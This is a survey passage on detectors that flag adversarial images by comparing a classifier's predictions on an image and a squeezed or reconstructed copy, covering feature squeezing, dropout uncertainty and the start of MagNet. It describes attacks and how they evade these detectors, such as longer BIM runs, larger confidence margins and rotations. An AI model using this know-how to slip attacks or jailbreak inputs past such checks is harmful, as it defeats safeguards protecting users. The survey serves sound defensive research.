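# Feature squeezing, MagNet and other detectors that compare predictions to find adversarial images

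## Adversarial images and the idea of detecting them, up to early 2017

An adversarial image is one that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups tried to catch such images by running a classifier on both the image as received and a simplified or reconstructed copy, then flagging the image if the two predictions disagreed. Feature squeezing and MagNet are the best-known detectors of this kind. Researchers have since applied the idea to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to catch jailbreak inputs, which are meant to make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

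### What an adversarial image does to a classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Its last step, the softmax function, turns the network's raw scores (the logits) into one number per class, each between 0 and 1, with a total of 1. This list is the prediction vector, and researchers treat its entries as class probabilities. The class with the largest entry is the classifier's answer. For a clearly written 7, a good digit classifier gives the entry for 7 a value close to 1.

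A small, well-chosen change to the pixels can make a network assign most of the probability to another class. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified as a panda and changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. In a test on handwritten digits with a larger change, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images and gave its answers an average probability of 97.6%. An operator therefore can't find adversarial images just by looking for low-confidence predictions.

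Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the large effects of such small changes to the nearly linear behaviour of the networks. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top x$. If every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, however big the image is, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of pixels. Invisible changes to many thousands of pixel values can therefore add up to a large change in the sum.

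Formally, let $g(x)$ be the class that the classifier assigns to a correctly classified image $x$. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, count an altered image $x'$ as adversarial if

$$g(x') \neq g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

where $\Delta$ measures the distortion and $\epsilon$ is the most that the attacker may spend. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a class $t$ beforehand and needs $g(x') = t$.

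Papers on adversarial images commonly measure distortion in three ways. The $L_0$ norm counts how many pixels differ, regardless of how much. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, so an attacker under an $L_\infty$ limit can change every pixel, but only slightly. All three norms approximate what a person would notice, but none does so very well.

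### The standard attacks and test images

The papers on detection mostly test against the same handful of attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the 2014 paper, moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in a single step, each in the direction that should increase the classifier's error. The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), takes many smaller steps of the same kind and clips the result after each one so that it stays within $\epsilon$ of the original. *DeepFool*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), was designed to measure how robust a classifier is, and looks for the smallest change that crosses the nearest boundary between classes. It treats the boundaries as flat, takes a step, and recalculates. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA),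 by Papernot and colleagues, makes large changes to a few pixels, repeatedly picking those that most raise the score of the target class relative to the others.

The strongest attacks of the period came from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, with one version for each norm. The $L_2$ version searches for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

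where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$. The left-hand term keeps the distortion small. The other term falls as the target class $t$ overtakes its closest rival, and stops falling once $t$ leads by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ yields images that the classifier gets wrong with more confidence. The attack finds the weight $c$ by binary search. This layout, distance plus a penalty, is also easy to extend: an attacker who has a further condition to meet can add another penalty for it.

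The test images come mainly from three collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, and ordinary networks classify more than 99% of its test images correctly. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes, and the best networks of 2017 classified about 95% of its test images correctly. The 2012 competition version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. It is much harder than the other two, and the small network that Xu and colleagues ran on it ranked the right class first for only 68% of the images.

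Xu and colleagues ran each attack on 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the average results, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The targeted attacks aimed at the next class in the list.

| Attack | Norm | Goal | Largest change to a pixel | Pixels changed | Success rate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $L_\infty$ | any wrong class | 0.016 | 99.7% | 85% | 0.02 |
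| BIM | $L_\infty$ | any wrong class | 0.008 | 99.3% | 92% | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | $L_2$ | any wrong class | 0.028 | 99.5% | 98% | 0.4 |
| JSMA | $L_0$ | chosen class | 0.896 | 7.9% | 100% | 8.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_2$ | chosen class | 0.034 | 76.8% | 100% | 10.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_\infty$ | chosen class | 0.012 | 99.0% | 100% | 225 |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_0$ | chosen class | 0.650 | 1.9% | 100% | 367 |

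An $L_0$ attack changes a few pixels, often by a lot, while an $L_\infty$ attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so there is no obvious reason why one detector should be good at finding both.

Defending a classifier is much easier on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The same FGSM attack changed MNIST pixel values by 0.302, nearly twenty times as much as on CIFAR-10, and still succeeded only 46% of the time. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so a network has few intermediate values to be sensitive to. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore warned against judging a defence on MNIST alone.

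### From correcting predictions to rejecting inputs

Researchers first tried to build classifiers that label adversarial images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues added correctly labelled FGSM images to the training data, a method called adversarial training. This cut the error rate on FGSM images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network still gave its remaining wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%. Adversarial training also requires more computation, and it prepares the network for the kinds of attack in the training data, while an attacker may use other kinds.

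Another proposed defense was defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the softened prediction vectors of a first one. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%, but only because distillation happens to make the inputs to the softmax very large, which stops the standard attacks from working. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled those inputs back down and made two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, their new attacks succeeded on every image.

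By early 2017, no defence reliably gave the right class for an adversarial image, so several groups took up the less ambitious goal of detecting such images. A detector only has to flag an image as suspicious, without determining its correct class, and the system can then refuse to classify it. Xu and colleagues give practical cases where refusing is useful. A drone can fly back to its base, and the operator of an online classifier can identify and block a client who keeps sending suspicious images, perhaps before any of them succeeds.

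A detector typically computes a score for each image and flags the image when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the detector flags. Xu and colleagues separately count attempts that fail to change the classifier's answer. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate images that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Most images that reach a working classifier are harmless, so even a modest false positive rate can mean that most flagged images are legitimate. Suppose 10 images out of 10,000 are adversarial. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate will flag nine of them, along with about 500 legitimate images. Xu and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of at most 5% when they set their thresholds, which is rather lenient by this reckoning.

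Some papers instead report the ROC-AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random legitimate one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%. The ROC-AUC makes detectors easy to compare, but it includes thresholds that no operator would choose, so a detector with a ROC-AUC of 90% may still have a low detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

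### What the attacker knows

None of these numbers means much unless the reader knows what the attacker knew. In a static attack, the attacker targets only the classifier and ignores the detector. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the type of defence and its training method, but not its exact parameters. The attacker can train a similar defence and attack that, hoping that the resulting images will also fool the real one, as adversarial images often work on more than one model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and designs an image to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's score below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper draws much the same distinctions, calling the attackers zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. It treats the static test as a minimum, since a detector that misses attacks made without knowledge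 of it will also miss attacks designed to evade it.

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, use "blackbox" for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters and training procedure, and lacks only the parameters of the defence. The word more commonly means an attacker who can only observe the target model's outputs, as the glossary in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it. MagNet's "blackbox" scores therefore measure how well it handles static attacks by someone with full access to the classifier.

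### Three families of detector

Xu and colleagues sorted the detectors of the time into three families: sample statistics, trained detectors and prediction inconsistency.

Detectors based on sample statistics check whether inputs resemble the legitimate data. Grosse and colleagues proposed a statistical test that compares a batch of inputs with a batch of normal ones, which can reveal an attack but cannot identify which images are adversarial. Kernel density estimation can be applied to a single image. It measures how close the image lies to the training images of the class the classifier assigned to it, using the activations of the network's last hidden layer as coordinates.

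A trained detector learns to tell adversarial images from normal ones using labelled examples of both. Metzen and colleagues attached a small detection network to a middle layer of the classifier, while Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an additional class for adversarial images. Both methods need a large supply of adversarial images, and the resulting detector may work only on the attacks that produced them. Meng and Chen point out that Metzen's detector raised many false alarms when trained on faint perturbations and missed faint perturbations when trained on strong ones.

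Prediction inconsistency methods obtain several predictions for the same input and measure how far they disagree, on the theory that a perturbation tuned to fool one model may not fool a slightly different one. They need no model of what adversarial images look like. Feature squeezing and MagNet both make this comparison by changing the image. Xu and colleagues had a low opinion of sample statistics, but they were proposing a competing method, so their judgment deserves some caution. The earliest detector they place in the prediction-inconsistency family did better when combined with a statistical measure.

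### Disagreement among random sub-networks

That detector came from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, and it changes the network where the later designs change the image. It relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's hidden units at each step to prevent overfitting. Normally the units all stay on once training is over. Feinman and colleagues kept dropout running and passed each image through the network 50 times, each time with a different random selection switched off. This gives 50 prediction vectors $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$ from 50 sub-networks, and the score is their variance:

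$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i^\top \hat{y}_i - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i\right)^\top \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i\right)$$

$U$ is 0 if all 50 sub-networks are certain of the same class, and 0.5 if half are certain of one class and half of another. Gal and Ghahramani had shown that a network with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which is why the variance can serve as a measure of the model's uncertainty. That uncertainty should be high for images unlike the training data. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017), which appeared the same month, also found that the uncertainty of dropout networks separated adversarial images from ordinary test images, while a network without dropout was overconfident on the adversarial ones.

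The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of house-number photographs), and all the attacks were static. As a sensible control, each adversarial image was paired with a copy of the original containing random noise as large as the adversarial change, which the detector was supposed to accept. The signal was clear against most attacks. For the Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ attack, uncertainty was higher on the adversarial image than on its original in 98.5% of cases on MNIST and 92.9% on CIFAR-10.

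BIM was the exception. Feinman and colleagues ran it in two ways. When the attack stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake, uncertainty rose in 83.4% of cases on CIFAR-10. When it continued well past that point, uncertainty rose in only 4.0%, probably because the longer attack pushes the image so far into the wrong class's region that the sub-networks all agree on the wrong answer. An attacker who didn't know about the detector could therefore suppress its signal just by letting the attack run longer.

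Kernel density filled this gap, since it fell in 98.8% of those same cases, and Feinman and colleagues combined the two measures in a logistic regression. The combined detector reached a ROC-AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. Its weakest result was 72.2%, for FGSM on CIFAR-10. They describe the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. This is true of the two measures, but they fitted the regression to adversarial images from the same attacks they tested it on, so the combined scores are limited evidence of how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks.

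The uncertainty measure also works only on networks that use dropout. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a later survey, described this as a drastic limit on its usefulness, because newer designs were getting better results from batch normalisation, another way of stabilising training. For a classifier without dropout, the defender needs another source of predictions to compare.

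## Feature squeezing, 2017 to 2018: comparing predictions on an image and a simplified copy

Feature squeezing gets its second prediction by changing the image, so it works with any classifier, with or without dropout. The fixed operation that simplifies the image, such as rounding its colours, is called a squeezer.

Weilin Xu and colleagues released a first version of their paper in April 2017 and a short follow-up note in May. Xu presented the final version at a security conference in San Diego on 21 February 2018, according to *Feature Squeezing at NDSS* (2018), a post by Xu's group, the Security Research Group at the University of Virginia. The first version tested detection against two attacks on MNIST. The final version covered eleven attacks and three datasets and used a different rule for setting the alarm threshold.

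### Why discarding detail should expose an attack

Feature squeezing is based on the observation that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs. An MNIST pixel can take 256 shades of grey, but people read the digit just as easily when every pixel is black or white. Reducing each pixel to two values cuts the number of possible 784-pixel images from $2^{6272}$ to $2^{784}$.

Every photograph has an enormous number of near-duplicates that look the same to a person, and an attacker needs only one that the classifier gets wrong. A squeezer turns many of these near-duplicates into a single image. Xu and colleagues expected the prediction for a legitimate image to stay the same after squeezing, because the lost detail never mattered for the class. They expected squeezing to remove part of an adversarial image's carefully tuned perturbation and change the prediction, often back to the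 right class. They offered this as an intuition supported by experiments and said that a theory of adversarial examples was still out of reach.

A defender could also skip the comparison and use only the prediction on the squeezed copy, but this creates a new weakness. Suppose the squeezer turns each pixel black or white at a cutoff of 0.5, and an attacker sends an image in which every pixel is either 0.499 or 0.501. A person sees plain grey, while the squeezed copy can be any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. Comparing the original with the copy can reveal this trick, which is one reason Xu and colleagues recommended squeezing for detection and advised against using it alone.

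### Rounding the colours

The simplest squeezer reduces the bit depth, meaning the number of bits that record each pixel value. With values $x$ between 0 and 1, reducing to $i$ bits gives

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{\operatorname{round}\left((2^i - 1)\,x\right)}{2^i - 1}$$

At 4 bits the multiplier is 15, which leaves 16 possible values spaced about 0.067 apart. The Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$ attack changed CIFAR-10 pixel values by at most 0.012 on average, and what rounding does to a change of that size depends on where the pixel started:

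| Pixel before the attack | Times 15, rounded | Squeezed | Pixel after the attack | Times 15, rounded | Squeezed | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.520 | 7.800 → 8 | 0.533 | 0.532 | 7.980 → 8 | 0.533 | 0 |
| 0.495 | 7.425 → 7 | 0.467 | 0.507 | 7.605 → 8 | 0.533 | about 0.067 |

The change vanishes at 0.520 but becomes more than five times as large at 0.495. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that also retested several detectors, warns that a poorly built squeezer may enlarge the perturbation.

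If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a change of 0.012 would push about 18% of them over a rounding boundary, and each of those would move by 0.067 after rounding. Since 18% of 0.067 is 0.012, rounding would leave the average change the same but concentrate it in fewer pixels. That can still ruin an attack that depends on a precise combination of small changes.

MNIST is a much easier case, because most of its pixels lie near 0 or 1 and 1-bit rounding has only one boundary, at 0.5. A pixel that starts below 0.25 or above 0.75 rounds to the same value after any change of up to 0.25. In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM at a strength of 0.3, and its accuracy fell to 10.74%. Rounding those images to 1 bit before classification raised accuracy to 94.44%. Even at a strength of 0.4, which visibly damages the digits, accuracy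 with rounding was 89.54%.

The results were much weaker on CIFAR-10. Rounding to 3 bits barely changed accuracy on legitimate images but improved accuracy on FGSM images only slightly. Rounding to 1 bit helped more but lowered accuracy on legitimate images from 91.46% to 78.81%. Xu and colleagues concluded that rounding alone was not effective enough for CIFAR-10.

### Smoothing over neighbouring pixels

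Median smoothing slides a small window across the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. If a 3 × 3 window holds eight pixels at 0.1 and one that an attacker has raised to 1, the median is still 0.1, so the altered pixel disappears, however extreme its value. The filter is therefore better suited to countering $L_0$ attacks, which make large changes to a few scattered pixels, than faint changes that cover the whole image. If every pixel in the window rises by 0.01, the median rises by 0.01 too.

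In the same first version, Xu and colleagues ran JSMA on 1,000 MNIST images, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.40%. A 3 × 3 median filter raised it to 97.60%. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, a 2 × 2 filter raised accuracy from 1% to 84%.

The third squeezer, non-local means, looks beyond the immediate neighbourhood. For each small patch $p$ it searches a wider area for similar patches $q_i$ and replaces $p$ with their weighted average,

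$$p' = \sum_i w(p, q_i)\, q_i$$

where $w$ is the weight given to each patch. The patches share the real content of the image, such as an edge or a texture, while a faint perturbation tends to differ from one patch to the next and so partly averages out. This squeezer preserves edges better than the median filter. A label such as 13-3-2 gives its settings: a search area 13 pixels wide, patches 3 pixels wide and a filter strength of 2.

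In their conference talk, Xu and colleagues showed how the two smoothing filters affected predictions for one photograph of an airplane. The classifier labeled the original an airplane with 94.4% confidence. After a BIM attack it labeled the image a truck with 99.9% confidence, and after a JSMA attack, an automobile with 56.5%. Median smoothing changed the BIM image's label back to airplane at 99.9%, but changed the JSMA image's label to ship at 46.0%. Non-local means restored the airplane label in both cases, at 80.8% for BIM and 70.0% for JSMA. Even a wrong label such as ship can help a detector catch an attack, as long as the squeezed prediction differs enough from the prediction on the same image before squeezing.

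### The score and the threshold

To measure the disagreement, Xu and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two prediction vectors, which is their $L_1$ distance:

$$s(x) = \sum_k \left| g_k(x) - g_k(x_{\text{squeezed}}) \right|$$

Here $g_k$ is the probability the classifier gives class $k$. The score is 0 when the predictions are identical and 2 when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and another after it. Half the score is the share of the probability that moved between classes.

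The threshold for CIFAR-10 in the final paper was 1.1402, so the detector raised an alarm when more than 57% of the probability moved. The following cases apply this threshold to an invented classifier with three classes:

| Image | Prediction on the original | Prediction on the squeezed copy | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, undone by squeezing | (0.02, 0.95, 0.03) | (0.88, 0.08, 0.04) | 0.86 + 0.87 + 0.01 = 1.74 | rejected |
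| Legitimate | (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | (0.80, 0.13, 0.07) | 0.10 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.20 | accepted |
| Adversarial, survives squeezing | (0.02, 0.95, 0.03) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.10 | accepted |

The last image gets a lower score than the legitimate one. The detector measures how much a prediction depends on fine detail, so it cannot detect a wrong prediction that barely changes when the image is simplified.

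Comparing the full prediction vectors gives the detector more information than comparing only the top classes, and lets it ignore some harmless changes of class. For example, 1-bit rounding changed the predicted class on 34 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Many of these were digits that a person would also find hard to read, and several scored as low as 0.1 because the classifier had given two classes nearly equal probability on the original image.

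No single squeezer works well against every attack, so the final detector runs several and takes the largest score:

$$s_{\text{joint}}(x) = \max_j s_j(x)$$

where $s_j$ is the score for squeezer $j$. The first version also compared the squeezed copies with each other, while the final one compares each copy only with the original. With three squeezers, the classifier has to process every image four times. The method requires no training of a new network, however, and leaves the classifier itself unchanged.

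Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only legitimate images, choosing a value that at most 5% of those images' scores exceeded. In their 2017 tests, they had instead chosen the threshold that best separated legitimate from adversarial images, which tuned the detector to the attacks it would face. The later method is more realistic because a real defender doesn't know what attack is coming.

### What squeezing does to legitimate images

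Squeezing also discards some detail that the classifier uses. The talk by Xu and colleagues gives the classifier's accuracy with and without each squeezer, on legitimate images and on the images from their attacks:

| Dataset | Squeezer | Accuracy on legitimate images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 99.43% | 13.0% |
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding | 99.33% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet | none | 69.70% | 2.78% |
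| ImageNet | 4-bit rounding | 68.00% | 52.11% |
| ImageNet | median, 2 × 2 | 65.40% | 68.11% |
| ImageNet | non-local means, 11-3-4 | 65.40% | 57.11% |

With the median filter, the ImageNet classifier was more accurate on attacked images than on legitimate ones. This is less surprising given that all the attacks started from images it had classified correctly. In the first version of the paper, the 2 × 2 median filter reduced accuracy on legitimate CIFAR-10 images from 92.57% to 85.92%. Rounding to 5 bits reduced it by less than one percentage point.

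Squeezing does not directly reduce accuracy when it is used for detection, because an image that passes the test keeps its original prediction. But if squeezing changes the predictions for many legitimate images, the defender has to raise the threshold to limit false alarms, and more attacks then score below it. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues could set the threshold at 0.0005 for 1-bit rounding, 0.0029 for the 2 × 2 median filter and 0.039 for the more aggressive 3 × 3 filter. The joint detector for CIFAR-10 needed a threshold of 1.1402, nearly 400 times the 0.0029 used by its MNIST counterpart, because about one legitimate photograph in twenty scored that high.

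### The first tests, in April and May 2017

In the April tests, the detector caught nearly all the adversarial images. Xu and colleagues applied FGSM at three strengths to the 10,000 MNIST test images and used 1-bit rounding as the squeezer. On the held-out half of the data, the detector missed only 30 of 15,000 attacked images and flagged 22 of 5,000 legitimate ones. It also caught most of the attempts that had failed to fool the classifier. With a 3 × 3 median filter, it flagged 98.80% of JSMA images and 0.40% of legitimate ones. However, these were older attacks on the easiest dataset, and Xu and colleagues tuned the threshold in each test on images from the same attack.

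A month later, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested feature squeezing against the strongest attacks then known. They ran all three Carlini-Wagner attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without a chosen target class, and used a 2 × 2 median filter as the only squeezer. The filter cut the success rate of the targeted attacks from nearly 100% to below 6% on both datasets, and often restored the correct class. Against the untargeted attacks, it raised accuracy from zero to between 82% and 94% on MNIST and between 66% and 71% on CIFAR-10.

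For detection, the note mixed these 6,000 adversarial images from each dataset with 6,000 legitimate ones:

| Dataset | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Overall accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1147 | 99.33% | 1.73% | 98.80% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7423 | 95.27% | 20.27% | 87.50% | 87.11% |

The CIFAR-10 detector raised a false alarm on one legitimate image in five, too many for most purposes. Xu and colleagues blamed the classifier, which was right on only 78.3% of legitimate images, and on 73.0% after smoothing, so its predictions were unstable even without an attack. Their explanation is plausible, and it means the detector's quality depends on the classifier it protects. They switched to much more accurate networks for the final paper.

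### The eleven-attack test of 2018

The final paper by Xu and colleagues used a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a small MobileNet for ImageNet. Each attack started from 100 correctly classified images. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool ran once each. JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks each ran twice, once targeting the next class in the list and once targeting the class the model considered least likely, for a total of eleven attacks. The paper did not test DeepFool on MNIST or JSMA on ImageNet.

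They added an equal number of legitimate images and split the data in half, one half for setting the threshold and the other for measuring the results. The attacks were all static. The joint detector performed as follows:

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Failed attempts flagged | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding; median 2 × 2 | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 20.00% | 99.44% |
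| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding; median 2 × 2; non-local means 13-3-2 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 22.22% | 95.74% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding; median 2 × 2; non-local means 11-3-4 | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 25.00% | 94.24% |

The ImageNet detector had a false positive rate above its 5% target. With nine attacks of 100 images each, the test half would have held about 450 legitimate photographs, so part of the excess may be due to chance. A threshold set on a few hundred images is still likely to miss its target rate somewhat.

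Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that worked best across all the attacks. The detectors therefore had some help from adversarial images, even though the threshold used none. For ImageNet, the best combination included 5-bit rounding, although 3-bit rounding was the better squeezer on its own.

The case for using several squeezers is clearest on MNIST, where the talk by Xu and colleagues breaks the detection rates down by attack:

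| Attack | Norm | 1-bit rounding | Median 2 × 2 | Joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $L_\infty$ | 100% | 73.1% | 100% |
| BIM | $L_\infty$ | 97.9% | 27.7% | 97.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_\infty$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_2$ | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_0$ | 55.6% | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| JSMA | $L_0$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ attack, the two squeezers caught partly different images, so together they did better than either one alone. But adding squeezers can also lower the detection rate, because each one gives a legitimate image another chance to get a high score, and the joint threshold has to rise to compensate. On ImageNet, the best single squeezer caught 95% of the images from the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack aimed at the next class, while the joint detector caught 91%. Xu and colleagues suspected that a separate threshold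 for each squeezer would avoid this loss, but they left it for future work.

The paper also compared feature squeezing with MagNet at matched false positive rates and ran a small test on MNIST with an attacker who knew the detector.

### The attacks that got through

The averages for the colour datasets hide two bad results. These are the detection rates for FGSM and BIM, two of the earlier attacks in the set:

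| Attack | CIFAR-10, best single squeezer | CIFAR-10, joint detector | ImageNet, best single squeezer | ImageNet, joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.75% | 20.8% | 35.85% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 55% | 55.0% | 55.56% | 64.4% |

Each percentage is based on about 50 images, so a difference of a few points means little, but the gap between these attacks and the others is far too large to be noise. On CIFAR-10, FGSM fooled the classifier in 85% of attempts and the detector missed about 79% of those successes, so roughly two in three attempts fooled the classifier undetected. FGSM is also far faster than the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack, which the joint detector caught every time when the attack targeted the next class.

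The overall detection rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of Carlini-Wagner, while FGSM and BIM accounted for only two. The same detector would have averaged much lower than 84.53% on a test with the opposite proportions.

Xu and colleagues called the result surprising and suspected that FGSM and BIM escaped detection because they make larger changes, while these squeezers are best at removing small ones. The May note had similarly said that the Carlini-Wagner attacks leave little for a squeezer to undo because they search for the smallest change that works. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), which proposed a competing statistical test, used the weak CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results as a benchmark and repeated Xu and colleagues' explanation.

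This explanation fits FGSM, which changed pixel values by up to 0.016, the most of any $L_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10. It fits BIM less well, because BIM changed pixel values by at most 0.008, less than the 0.012 of the Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$ attack, yet was harder to detect. Another possibility is that BIM pushes the image further into the region of the wrong class than it needs to. Feinman and colleagues had seen something similar with dropout, where a longer BIM attack made the sub-networks give the same wrong answer. Squeezing would leave the wrong prediction for such an image in place, as in the third case of the worked example.

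### A later retest with stronger attacks

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* rebuilt the detector with nearly the same squeezers and again used static attacks. With the false positive rate set at about 5%, the average detection rate was 94.61% on MNIST, 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.07% on SVHN and 28.55% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.

The MNIST figure is close to the original result for MNIST, while the CIFAR-10 figure is about half the original result for CIFAR-10. Compared with the original test, the review used a less accurate CIFAR-10 classifier (89.11%), only untargeted attacks, and much larger distortions. Its weakest BIM attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), roughly four times the limit for BIM in the original test.

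The results for individual attacks on CIFAR-10 help to separate the two explanations:

| Attack | Largest change allowed | Detection rate, attack made on the target classifier | Detection rate, attack made on a similar classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 29.33% | 42.18% |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 35.34% | 44.75% |
| FGSM | 32/255 | 32.83% | 37.28% |
| BIM | 8/255 | 8.74% | 54.16% |
| BIM | 16/255 | 0.34% | 22.04% |

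FGSM images were about as easy to detect at a distortion limit of 32/255 as at 8/255, although the review attributes the missed detections to distortion and says the squeezers suit only small changes. BIM, which uses a larger limit to refine its attack over many steps, became almost undetectable when the limit doubled. Only 0.34% of BIM images were then detected, less than the 5.07% of legitimate photographs that were wrongly flagged.

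The last column is consistent with this explanation. Its images came from an attack on a similar network, and the detector caught far more of the BIM images despite the same distortion limit. These images were presumably less well tuned to the target classifier, so squeezing disturbed them more easily. But for the Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$ attack, the detection rate fell from 56.18% to 29.61% when the images came from the similar network. Distortion and overshoot probably both matter, but neither seems to explain all the results.

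An attack's settings can matter as much as the choice of attack. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), which proposed a competing detector, found that feature squeezing detected only 30.4% of adversarial images from a Carlini-Wagner attack by someone who knew the classifier but not the detector. Part of the difference from the original results may be due to a larger value of $\kappa$, the lead that the attack requires for the wrong class, which should make the wrong answer harder for squeezing to change.

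Squeezing also does little against changes that are not fine detail. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* included an attack that only shifts and rotates the image, and on CIFAR-10 the detector caught 22.46% of the successful attacks. Rounding and smoothing a rotated photograph leave it rotated, so the classifier usually makes the same mistake on both copies.

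## MagNet, 2017: measuring how far an image lies from normal data

Feature squeezing relies on operations that its designers picked by hand, such as a median filter, which applies the same rule to every image whether it shows a truck or static. MagNet, which Meng and Chen presented in 2017, replaces these operations with an autoencoder trained on normal images. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted internal representation. Ideally, an autoencoder trained only on handwritten digits will reproduce digits well and everything else badly.

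MagNet uses autoencoders to measure how unusual an image is, to make a copy of the image so that the classifier's predictions for the two can be compared, and to clean the image before classification. Like feature squeezing, it leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no adversarial images for training.

### The manifold hypothesis

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like noise. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out that even the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image. The manifold hypothesis holds that real data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives the example of pictures of 3D objects under different lighting. Every pixel may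 change from one picture to the next, but physical laws allow the pixels to change together in only a few independent ways.

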